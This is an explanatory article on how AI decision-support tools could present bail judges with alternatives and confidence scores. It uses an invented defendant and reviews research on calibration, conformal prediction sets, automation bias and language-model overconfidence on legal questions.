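# Showing judges alternatives and confidence scores instead of a single AI recommendation

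## What would a judge see instead of a single recommendation?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or advice but leaves the decision to them. Some courts in the United States use such systems at bail hearings, where a judge decides what happens to a defendant between arrest and trial. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) describes one example, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA converts a defendant's age, pending charge and seven measures of criminal history into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A separate flag marks a high risk of arrest for a violent offense. Local officials and lawyers agree in advance which conditions of release go with which scores, so the judge receives one recommended option along with the scores,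 but may decide otherwise. Fresno County's leaflet *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* presents the scores as an addition to everything else a judge considers, including the arguments of the prosecutor and defense counsel.

Some designers want to replace the single recommendation with several possible decisions, each with a measure of the system's confidence. Others would drop the recommendation and give the judge arguments or evidence. Both groups hope judges will then choose for themselves, rely less on the system and be easier to hold to account.

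A judge who sees only a recommended release level cannot tell how close the case came to a different level. In the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and the Calaveras County Probation Department, a failure-to-appear score of 4 corresponds to a 73% likelihood of appearing in court, and a score of 5 to 69%. For a defendant whose new-arrest score is 3, that difference of four percentage points changes the recommendation from Level 1 to Level 2.

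### One bail case on six screens

Marcus Hale, an invented defendant aged 26, is charged with breaking into a closed shop at night. He has one conviction for shoplifting and none for violence. He missed a court date two years ago, works part-time, and lives with his sister. The judge has four options: release on a promise to appear, supervised release with weekly check-ins, cash bail, and detention. These options do not have equal standing everywhere. The standards of NAPSA, the American association of pretrial services agencies, call for bail laws that presume release without money, starting with the defendant's own promise and moving up to supervision and similar conditions.

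The table shows Hale's case on six displays. All the numbers are invented.

| Display | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Supervised release. |
| Recommendation with a confidence score | Supervised release. Confidence: 62%. |
| Ranked list with scores | Supervised release 62%, promise to appear 21%, cash bail 12%, detention 5%. |
| Prediction set | Supervised release; promise to appear. A note adds that such lists contain the correct answer in at least 80% of cases. |
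| Two-sided display | Left: an argument for supervised release (steady work, family, no violence). Right: an argument for detention (a missed court date, a serious charge). No recommendation. |
| Hypothesis-driven support | An empty field. The judge enters "cash bail" and receives evidence for it (the missed court date) and against it (he could not pay; check-ins address the same risk). No recommendation. |

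The 62% is easy to misread as a risk score. It is a confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely its own answer is to be correct. A risk score, such as those of the PSA, is an estimate of how likely a future event is, and it doesn't show how sure the tool is of that estimate. Hale might have a 27% risk of missing court while the system has 62% confidence that supervised release is the right order. It is far from obvious what would make a bail order "correct".

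A confidence score would be new to many courtrooms, but researchers have long treated it as an ordinary addition to an AI recommendation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which tested whether AI explanations help people decide, used a recommendation with a confidence score as its baseline because this was a stronger and more widely accepted comparison than a recommendation alone.

The ranked list goes further and puts a number on every option. An experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used this kind of display with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group of 20 participants saw the AI's predicted answer and the probability it gave each option. That screen still singled out one answer. Any ranked list does the same in practice, because one option has to come first. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live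 Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) suspects that people may fixate on the most probable option just as they do on a recommendation.

Miller suggests showing a short set of likely options, perhaps without their probabilities. He sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that starts from seven possible conditions and highlights three, leaving the doctor to choose among them. A prediction set in the strict sense adds a guarantee, missing from his sketch, that the list will contain the correct answer at a rate the designer fixes in advance. On Hale's screen, the set contains two options. The judge can still order cash bail or detention, which are left off the list, but the display doesn't help her think about either.

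The two-sided display removes the ranking too. *A Frictional Design Approach*, presented by Fregosi and Cabitza at a 2024 workshop, describes a planned test of this display on hate speech. Participants would first classify a sentence themselves and state their confidence. They would then see two AI-written arguments side by side, one for calling the sentence hate speech and one against, and decide again. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes two medical versions, one in which a single system argues for both diagnoses and another in which two systems argue for one each. Fregosi's *How to Explain in XAI?* describes a study set up to test the hypothesis that users will see a dispute between two systems as something like a disagreement among experts, but grow suspicious of one system that contradicts itself.

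A two-sided format suits a yes-or-no question, but Hale's judge has four options, so somebody has to pick the two that get an argument. In the medical study, the researchers knew the correct diagnosis from the published case, and a clinician chose the most plausible rival to it. Nobody could do that for a live bail hearing, where the correct answer isn't known. Fregosi also writes that the arguments are "not necessarily factual" and that their purpose is to persuade. Unlike a lawyer's arguments, they would be presented without an opponent in the room to object.

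The designers call the two-sided display "Judicial AI" because judges weigh opposing arguments, not because it was made for courts, and most of the testing has taken place elsewhere. In the main published study, *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) asked 16 spine surgeons and radiologists to look for vertebral fractures in 18 X-ray images. In *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, Pe, Bortolotto and colleagues (2025) worked on the same kind of fracture. A web search found no tests with judges, lawyers or law students. Any findings about doctors apply to judges only by loose analogy, because a bail order can't be checked against a correct answer the way a fracture diagnosis can.

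In hypothesis-driven support, the judge proposes an option first and the software responds. Miller explains this with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against each option you raise. Hale's judge might try out cash bail, see that Hale could not pay, and then test supervised release the same way. The evidence against an option matters as much as the evidence for it. Miller cites a study of trainee anesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who settled on an early answer and then looked for evidence that it was wrong. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better.

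Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions that have medium or high stakes and leave time to explore. Bail decisions have high enough stakes, but a judge with a long list of hearings may not have the time. Miller also concedes that people who ignore a recommendation may ignore evidence as well, and that his approach is unlikely to reduce the mental effort of deciding.

### Following the tool and departing from it

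Suppose the software recommends cash bail for Hale because he missed a court date, but a hospital record in the file shows he was in surgery that day. A judge who signs the bail order without opening the file shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. The European Union's AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect, uses the same term. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* describes a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, and it requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to remain aware of that tendency. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law for concentrating on the companies that provide these systems and doing too little about design and context as causes of the bias. Showing judges alternatives and confidence scores is an attempt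 to address the design.

Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong. If a promise to appear was the right order for Hale, a judge who imposes cash bail on the software's advice has over-relied on it. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right, as when the software correctly recommends supervised release and the judge detains him because she distrusts computers. Neither is the same as automation bias. A judge who follows the software without ever opening a file has not over-relied on it if the recommendations happen to be right, and a careful judge who reads every page can still over-rely by accepting a bad one.

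Experiments sometimes blur this distinction. A parole study, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), measured automation bias as the percentage of decisions in which participants agreed with the AI, whether or not the AI was correct. Agreement was 58.85% with plain AI advice and 56.61% with explanations added, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.305). Even a large difference would have been hard to interpret, because the measure counts agreement with correct advice as bias.

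An override is a judge's decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. The notation in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) helps clarify what we can and cannot learn from an override. The tool's prediction, such as Hale's risk of missing court, is *y*. A rule D̄ turns that prediction into a recommended decision, D̄(*y*). The judge's actual decision is D, and λₖ(X) is the decision judge *k* would have made from the facts X alone, without any tool.

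An override occurs when D differs from D̄(*y*). Deference is harder to detect. If the tool recommends supervised release and the judge orders it, she may have deferred to the tool or intended that order all along. Only λₖ(X) would settle this, and the court file doesn't record it for a case in which the judge saw the tool. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that judges defer. Overrides are just as ambiguous, since a judge may override the tool because she spotted the hospital record or because she distrusts computers.

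The new displays make overrides even harder to count because they give no single recommendation to override. Hale's judge could come close to an override by ordering detention when the prediction set didn't include it, but a two-sided or hypothesis-driven screen has no equivalent. A court that switched displays therefore could not compare override rates before and after to learn whether its judges had become more independent.

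### Better informed, less deferential, easier to hold to account

The case for the new displays combines three claims. First, judges will be better informed, meaning they will know more true and relevant facts when they decide. Second, they will defer less, so their orders will depend less on what the software favors. Third, they will be easier to hold to account, in that a defendant, a higher court or the public will be able to find out why a judge decided as she did and make her answer for it. Any of these claims can be true without the other two.

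A judge may learn more from a ranked list and still defer just as much. The list shows Hale's judge that supervised release leads by 62 to 21, but she may still choose the top option in every case. Yacoby and colleagues interviewed eight sitting judges, one of whom tended to follow the PSA's recommendation "for purposes of consistency" when it did not differ much from the judge's own view. A display that revealed more close calls might give such a judge more occasions to follow the recommendation.

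Giving judges more information does not guarantee that they will be better informed. Yacoby and colleagues also showed the eight judges how the tool's recommendation would have changed if a defendant's history had been different. All eight at first mistook these hypothetical changes for facts about the defendant, and they generally ignored them once they understood.

A judge can defer less to an AI without being better informed. Another of the eight avoided deferring to the PSA's recommendations by ignoring them, saying, "I never look at these." Two persuasive arguments about Hale, one of them unfounded, could also lead his judge to make up her own mind, but with worse information than she had before. A laboratory study suggests that recommendations can also change how people decide without making them more accurate. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 lay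 people word puzzles and found no significant difference in accuracy between the displays, although recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before saying yes.

Accountability depends largely on records and rules beyond what the screen shows. A court could keep the single recommendation, log it in every case and require written reasons for each override. Hale's lawyer would then have something to appeal against, even if the judge had followed the software without thinking. But a judge could also test all four options on a hypothesis-driven display, reach a well-founded decision of her own and write one line in the order, leaving nobody outside her chambers able to reconstruct how she decided. Her feeling responsible would not help much, because holding a judge to account requires someone else who can check. The questionnaire that Fregosi and colleagues developed for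 doctors has separate items for the system's influence, ownership of the decision and responsibility, but it collects what users report about themselves.

The claims can also work against each other. Barot (2024), in *Believing or doubting*, an article from the research lab of France's data protection authority, points out that if responsibility for a decision attaches to the algorithm, the person in charge can feel they have something to lose by departing from its output, which encourages them to accept it. A rule that required written reasons only for overrides would improve the record, but it would similarly encourage Hale's judge to follow the recommendation by making that the easier choice.

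## What do the scores and the listed alternatives mean in a legal case?

Hale's screen showed a confidence score of 62% for the recommendation and a 27% risk that he would miss court. These two numbers can vary independently. A tool might calculate the 27% from the records of 10,000 similar defendants, 2,700 of whom missed a court date, or from the records of just 11, three of whom did. The judge would see the same risk score either way, although 11 records are far too few to support it.

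A confidence score gives a judge the same information as a risk score only when the system's answer is a forecast. For example, 73% confidence that a defendant will appear in court is the same estimate as a 27% risk that he won't. But "supervised release" is an order, and waiting to see what happens isn't enough to show whether an order was correct.

### Three readings of "80% confident"

Suppose the screen reads "Supervised release. Confidence: 80%." This could mean that judges would order supervised release in 80 of 100 cases like Hale's. Anyone with access to the court's records can check that claim against the orders judges made. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study of criminal sentencing, made a related comparison and found a strong correlation between the sentences that language models predicted and those that courts imposed. The predicted sentences were also close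 to the real ones in severity, which correlation alone would not establish, because predictions that were all twice too long would still correlate perfectly with the real sentences. The study did not test confidence scores, which would have required comparing each stated probability with how often the predictions given that probability were right.

A score of this kind reflects what the courts do. If the judges in a county routinely detain people who could safely go home, a system that predicts their orders well will show high confidence in detention. The missing 20% may also reflect differences among judges more than uncertainty about Hale. If four of the county's five judges would order supervised release and the fifth would order cash bail, more data about Hale would not raise the figure, but knowing which judge had the case would.

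The 80% could instead be a forecast of the chance that Hale will come to court if the judge orders supervised release. Courts record missed dates, so data can help here too. The forecast still does not determine the order, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal justice, treats the cutoff between low and high risk as a question of values that data cannot settle. At a 20% risk of a missed date, one county might release a defendant on a simple promise to appear, while another might require supervision.

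Finally, the screen could mean that the law probably requires supervised release. Some legal questions have an answer lawyers can look up. India's Specific Relief Act, for example, requires at least 30 days' written notice before the victim of a broken contract can hire someone else to perform it and claim the cost. Judges usually have more discretion in bail decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to study risk tools partly because a missed court date is a fairly clear benchmark, whereas the legal correctness of an opinion is "intrinsically difficult to measure".

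Past orders are a poor substitute for the law, because judges may respond to things they are legally required to ignore. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o, to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experimenters simulated a war crimes appeal, varying how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent. To predict judges' orders, a tool has to take sympathy into account wherever judges do, but a tool that applies the law should do so only where the law allows. The two tools could recommend different orders for Hale, both with high confidence, and both could be right about what they were built to estimate.

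### Outcomes that nobody observes

A county can check its risk scores against outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether he would have missed one if released. The released defendants are also not a random sample, because judges chose them.

An example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a tool gives each of 1,000 defendants a 30% risk of missing court. Judges detain the 400 who worry them most, 180 of whom would have missed court if released. They release the other 600, and 120 of them miss a date. The tool's prediction was right, because 300 of the 1,000 would have missed court if all had been released. But it appears to exaggerate the risk, because only 20% of the released defendants missed a date. If the judges had detained the more reliable defendants by mistake, the same tool would have appeared to understate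 the risk.

The seriousness of the problem depends on what judges respond to. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish information that a judge has and the tool lacks, such as expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo, from noise, such as the judge's own fatigue. When judges use real information to decide whom to detain, the released group is safer than the detained group. If judges differed from the tool only because of noise, released and detained defendants with the same score would be similar, and the comparison would be fairer.

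Release conditions also change the outcome. If Hale attends every hearing under weekly check-ins, the record cannot show whether he would have attended if released only on his promise to appear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that validation studies, which test a tool's predictions against real outcomes, often don't examine closely enough how those outcomes came about.

### Checking scores against the record

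Confidence scores are well calibrated if answers scored 60% are right 60% of the time, those scored 80% are right 80% of the time, and so on. Testing this requires many answers and a key to check them against. The table shows invented results for 200 answers from a legal research tool.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
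| 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

Researchers often summarize such a table by its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is (50 × 10 + 100 × 0 + 50 × 20) / 200 = 7.5 percentage points, usually written as 0.075. In general,

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of correct answers in the group and confₘ is its average confidence. The bars mean that gaps in either direction count as errors. Without them, the tool would look better than it is: its average confidence is 77.5% and it is right 75% of the time, a difference of only 2.5 points.

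Answers with 90% confidence were right no more often than answers with 60% confidence, which the summary doesn't show. A judge who checked only the low-confidence answers would therefore have gained nothing from the scores.

A tool can have a perfect ECE and still be useless for picking out wrong answers. If the invented tool gave all 200 answers a score of 75%, its confidence would match its accuracy exactly, but right and wrong answers would have the same score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this kind of example to distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones.

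Research on risk tools has mostly measured discrimination. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who missed court has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who appeared. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review that found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. Halving every risk score would change Hale's 27% to 13.5% but leave the AUC unchanged, because the defendants would stay in the same order.

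Very few validation studies report a measure of calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Courts therefore have reasonable evidence that defendants with high scores miss court more often, but much less evidence that a stated figure such as 27% is accurate. That matters whenever a county prints a percentage next to a score, as Calaveras County does.

Even if the model were well calibrated, 27% might not be the right figure for Hale. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a model's probabilities are calibrated only for the information the model has. Perhaps 27% of defendants with Hale's recorded history miss court, but his judge has read the hospital record and knows that he was in surgery on the day he missed. She can use that to narrow the group the figure describes. She could also be misled by worthless information,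 such as how he stands in the dock.

### How well does language models' confidence hold up on legal questions?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will give a confidence score if a user asks for one, but the scores tend to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on general questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right.

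The gap between confidence and accuracy was largest on hard questions. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but their true chance of success was 9.6%. On easy questions about science and reading passages, most models were less confident than they should have been. This pattern is a problem in court because judges have the most reason to want help with difficult cases. The models were also overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, but those puzzles require no knowledge of law.

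A more accurate model does not necessarily give better confidence scores. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues compared 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its actual chance of being right.

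Tests on legal questions are fewer and narrower. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three consumer assistants 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. They counted how often an assistant was wrong while reporting a confidence of at least 9.

| Assistant | Correct | Average confidence | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 |
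|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 of 60 (88.3%) | 9.4 | 4 (6.7%) |
| Perplexity | 46 of 60 (76.7%) | 8.8 | 9 (15.0%) |
| Meta AI | 41 of 60 (68.3%) | 9.1 | 19 (31.7%) |

All 19 of Meta AI's wrong answers came with a confidence score of 9 or 10. A lawyer who checked only the answers scored below 9 would have caught none of the errors.

The assistants did worst on ten problems about a 2018 amendment to the law on enforcing contracts, where they got between five and seven right. The answer to one problem depended on whether the amendment applied to older contracts. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it did not, then recalled that judgment in 2024. Meta AI treated the question as settled and gave its answer a confidence of 10. An accurate answer would have reported that the law itself was uncertain, which is different from the assistant being unsure what the law is.

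John and colleagues do not present their figures as a formal estimate of calibration. Their prompt told each assistant to act as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised the scores.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used questions with more clear-cut answers. Each question is a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the task is to choose which of five holdings, or rulings on a point of law, the passage cites it for. Demir compared six text-generating models with four "decision models", which instead return a probability for each option. He did not ask the text-generating models for a confidence score in the main experiment, so that experiment tests whether they abstained when they should have, not how reliable their stated confidence is.

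The experiment is directly relevant to ranked lists. Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar but wrong one in 1,670 of 5,314 questions and added the option "none of these" to every question. The text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the questions that had no correct one, and the decision models did so in 30% to 61%. Jev, the most cautious decision model, also chose "none of these" in 26% of the questions where the correct holding was present.

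Hale's ranked list had no "none of these" option, so its four percentages would have added up to 100 even if the right order had been one it left out, such as release to a drug treatment program. A high percentage for one option may simply mean that the others on the list are worse.

Some systems' probabilities were much better calibrated than others'. On these questions Jev had an ECE of 0.056, while Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, had an ECE of 0.504. A judge could not tell from the screen whether the scores she saw were well calibrated.

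Training can improve calibration without making a model very accurate. When Demir trained Qwen3-8B to imitate Jev's probabilities, its ECE fell to 0.025. The same model trained on the correct answers had an ECE of 0.023, but it was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the version that imitated Jev. If a vendor advertised only calibration error, the two versions would look equally good.

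These results come from one body of Indian contract law and one kind of question about American cases. Demir ran the text-generating models at their lowest reasoning settings and did not test the vendors' flagship models. Both studies also had an answer key, and a bail hearing doesn't have one.

### Building a prediction set for Hale

Conformal prediction, the usual method for building a prediction set, works with the output of almost any model. Suppose a different system from the one on Hale's first screen gives his four options probabilities of 0.46, 0.31, 0.15 and 0.08. The designer wants a list that omits the correct order in at most 10% of cases.

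The designer starts with 99 past cases that the model did not see in training and for which someone has marked the correct order. The designer scores each case by subtracting from 1 the probability that the model gave to the correct order, so a high score means the model did badly on that case. For example, a probability of 0.85 gives a score of 0.15, and a probability of 0.20 gives a score of 0.80.

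Next, the designer sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and picks one as the threshold. Its position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of past cases and α is the accepted error rate. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, that gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.72.

Now the designer scores each of Hale's options in the same way and keeps those that do not exceed the threshold.

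| Option | Model probability | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised release | 0.46 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Promise to appear | 0.31 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Cash bail | 0.15 | 0.85 | No |
| Detention | 0.08 | 0.92 | No |

The judge sees two options. The 90% rate follows from treating Hale's case as the hundredth in the series. If it resembles the other 99, the score of his correct order is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct order is on the list. In symbols, P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where X is the information about the case, C(X) is the list, Y is the correct order and α is 0.1. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, although a poor model will need long lists to reach 90%.

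The length of the list depends partly on the error rate the designer accepts, which the judge never sees. If the designer had accepted an error rate of 20%, the threshold would have been the 80th smallest score, perhaps 0.60, and only supervised release would have remained on the list. At 5%, the threshold would have been the 95th smallest score, perhaps 0.86, and the list would have included cash bail. The number of past cases also limits how short the list can be. With 99 cases, a designer who wants an error rate below 1% has to list every option every time.

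A prediction set, unlike a fixed list of three, can be short for cases that are easy for the model and long for harder ones. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, built both kinds for three classification tasks and then tested them on volunteers. The prediction sets averaged 1.68 to 2.49 options, depending on the task, and contained the correct answer nearly as often as the lists of three.

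With the simple score used for Hale, though, the length of the list can be a poor guide to uncertainty. An option needs a probability of at least 0.28 to be listed. If the model had given all four options 0.25, the most uncertain result possible, the judge would have seen an empty list. Other scoring methods reduce this problem by adding up the probabilities from the most likely option downwards, but a court would need to know which method its vendor had used.

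### What the 90% covers

Coverage, the share of cases in which the list contains the correct answer, is an average over many cases. Suppose four-fifths of defendants have a fixed address, and the lists contain the correct order in 94% of their cases but in only 74% of cases where the defendant has no fixed address. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 74% = 90%. The vendor's claim of 90% coverage is then true, even though the list omits the correct order for about one in four defendants without a fixed address.

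Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe these sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. The 90% is how often the method's lists are right across many cases, not the chance that Hale's list is right. No method can guarantee a useful rate for each individual case without further assumptions about the data. A designer can aim for 90% within chosen groups, but needs enough past cases in each. About 20 of the 99 cases would involve defendants without a fixed address, which is a small number for setting a separate threshold.

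Even the average is approximate in any one county, because a different 99 past cases would have given a somewhat different threshold. With so few cases, the actual rate would typically be about three percentage points away from 90%. Four times as many cases would halve that error.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble past ones. This assumption is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their statistical pattern. A legislature that abolished cash bail would break the assumption immediately, because some of the 99 correct orders would no longer be lawful. A court could break it less obviously by using the tool only for contested hearings after the designer had set the threshold on all hearings. Contested cases are probably harder, so the correct order would probably be missing from more than 10% of the lists.

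Hullman and colleagues describe methods that adjust the threshold as errors are discovered. These methods would be hard to use in bail cases because someone would first have to establish that the list had left out the correct order.

The list also leaves out the model's ranking. The model scored supervised release at 0.46 and the promise to appear at 0.31, but Hale's judge sees only that both are on the list. According to Hullman and colleagues, there is no single best way for a decision-maker to choose from such a set, whereas calibrated probabilities have a straightforward use. One cautious approach is to choose the option whose worst consequence is least bad. A judge who most fears missed hearings would then pick supervised release, and one who most fears needless restrictions would pick the promise to appear. The display leaves that choice to the judge, as its supporters intend, but the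 judge has to make it without the model's scores.

A judge can also infer too much from the list. Hullman and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which the decision-maker treats the coverage rate as the probability that this particular list contains the correct option. Suppose Hale's judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that detention is correct, 30% for supervised release, 15% for a promise to appear and 5% for cash bail. She sees the two-option list, assigns 90% to the options on it and 10% to those left off, and divides each share in proportion to her earlier views. Her figure for supervised release rises to 60%, and detention falls from 50% to 9%. The guarantee does not justify such a large change, because the 90% is not a probability for Hale's case in particular. It would take experiments to find out whether real judges reason this way.

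### Who marks the past orders as correct?

The method depends on 99 past cases, each labeled with the correct order. Cresswell and colleagues used data that came with correct labels, for tasks such as identifying an object in a photograph, but a county would have to create the labels for bail cases.

The easiest answers to check the tool against are the orders that judges made at the time. In about 90% of cases, the prediction set then contains the order a judge of that court would have made, which may not be the order the law requires. The 90% figure becomes harder to interpret once judges start using the tool. If they follow its suggestions, their orders will agree with it more often, and the next round of checks will make it look more accurate even if the decisions have not improved.

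Outcomes can't be used as the labels either, because they don't show which order was right. If Hale comes to court under supervised release, a promise to appear might have worked just as well. Supervision may still have been the best order the law allowed, given what the judge knew that day, even if he doesn't come.

A panel of experienced judges seems more promising. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude models and 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Because nobody knew the correct sentence, the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did, and all the models were closer to the average than the judges were. The researchers therefore suggested that, with suitable prompts, language models can sentence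 more accurately than human judges.

That conclusion does not follow from the model being close to the average. Suppose five judges impose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by an average of 2.4 years. A model's sentence of 7 years would differ from it by only one year. But if the law, properly applied, required 2 years, the model would be wrong by 5 years and the judges by an average of 4. The reasoning holds for a model that always gives exactly the average sentence, but not for one that is merely close to it, because only the exact average is guaranteed to be no further from the correct sentence than the judges are on average.

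The models' consistency doesn't show that their answers are correct either, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time. In the study, 123 people with long experience of sentencing disagreed about the same two files, and the researchers had no agreed answer to show who was right. A statement such as "80% confident that six years is correct" could not be checked against the judges' sentences, which could only show what share of the judges would have imposed six years or something near it.

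A panel could do the same for bail. The screen might then show that 80 of 100 judges who read similar files chose supervised release. That number has a clear meaning, and a defense lawyer could look into it. A county could provide an equally clear number based on its own past orders. Hale's screen had a note that such lists "contain the correct answer". It would be accurate to say only that they usually contain the order a judge in that court would have made.

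## Does showing confidence help people tell good advice from bad?

Bail decisions have no known correct answer, so the effect of a confidence score is easier to see on questions that do. Suppose a judge uses software to check points of law that a lawyer could look up, such as how much notice a statute requires. A confidence score beside each answer can improve her decisions only if it tends to be higher when the answer is right and she treats high-scoring answers differently from low-scoring ones. She must also do better than the software on the answers she rejects.

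### One hundred questions with good and bad scores

Suppose the software gets 70 of 100 questions right, while the judge would get 60 on her own. The software does much better on one half of the questions than on the other, and the judge does equally well on both halves.

| Questions | Software right | Judge right on her own | Calibrated score | Overconfident score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easier for the software | 45 | 30 | 90% | 99% |
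| 50 harder for the software | 25 | 30 | 50% | 80% |

The judge knows she is right about 60% of the time, so she accepts any answer with a score above 60% and works out the rest herself. With calibrated scores, she accepts the first 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and gets 30 of the other 50 right. She gets 75 right in total, more than either she or the software would alone.

With the overconfident scores, every answer scores above 60%, so she accepts them all and gets 70 right. The scores still separate the two halves, so a judge who knew to accept only answers above 90% would again get 75 right. Scores that were too low, such as 55% and 30%, would make her ignore the software and get 60 right.

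Confidence scores are worst when they are higher for the answers that are more often wrong. If the screen showed 90% for the harder half and 50% for the easier half, she would accept the 50 harder answers, of which only 25 were right, and get 30 of the others right herself. Her total of 55 would be lower than without the software.

Even calibrated scores help only if the judge can correctly answer enough of the questions that the software is more likely to get wrong. If she got 25 of those right instead of 30, using the scores would give her 70 correct answers in total, the same as copying every answer.

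### Do people do better with a score than without one?

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy ran an early test of confidence scores in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). Participants tended to trust recommendations with scores above 80% and doubt those below 60%, according to Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026). The scores therefore brought people's trust closer to the model's accuracy, but they did not improve the joint decisions. Summarizing the same experiment in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues add that better decisions also depended on whether people knew enough to make up for the model's errors.

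The LSAT experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* had a similar result. Each participant answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right. Those who also saw its probability for every option got 47.0%.

The scores did change what people did. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw the probabilities rejected its answer and found the right one 35.0% of the time, up from 27.5% without them. But they also agreed with the AI less often when it was right, 55.0% of the time instead of 62.5%. Because the AI was right more often than it was wrong, the extra doubt slightly lowered overall accuracy. With or without the probabilities, participants would have done better by copying the AI every time. A third group saw explanations written by a language model and got 72.5% right, so participants could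 benefit from additional help, just not from the probabilities.

The same researchers asked 100 people to find the missing panel in visual puzzles. Participants who saw probabilities got 60.5% right, which was not significantly different from the result when participants saw only the AI's answer. The researchers then took the answers this group had already given and replaced them with the AI's answer wherever its top probability was far enough ahead of the second. This raised accuracy to 69.5%. They devised the rule after the experiment, so that figure may be optimistic, but it suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that people did not use.

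Experts may give a score even less weight. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, watched 23 experienced trivia players compete in teams with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, a team first agreed on an answer, then saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations before making its final choice. One of the researchers reviewed the video recordings to find out why teams revised their answers. The players cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, and the confidence scores in 2.2%.

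They had good reason to ignore the scores. Teams were right 52.3% of the time when they followed the scores, although that figure comes from few decisions. On one question about the periodic table, an agent gave the wrong element with 93% confidence while another gave the right one with 87%. Different people had built the agents, and nobody had put the agents' scores on a common scale. A court that used two vendors' tools would face the same problem.

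The teams still did well, getting 81.7% of their final answers right, compared with 42.8% of their first ones. The researchers cannot say how much the scores contributed, because they did not assign scores at random or hide them from some teams. The players' stated reasons suggest the scores contributed very little.

### What happens when the scores are wrong?
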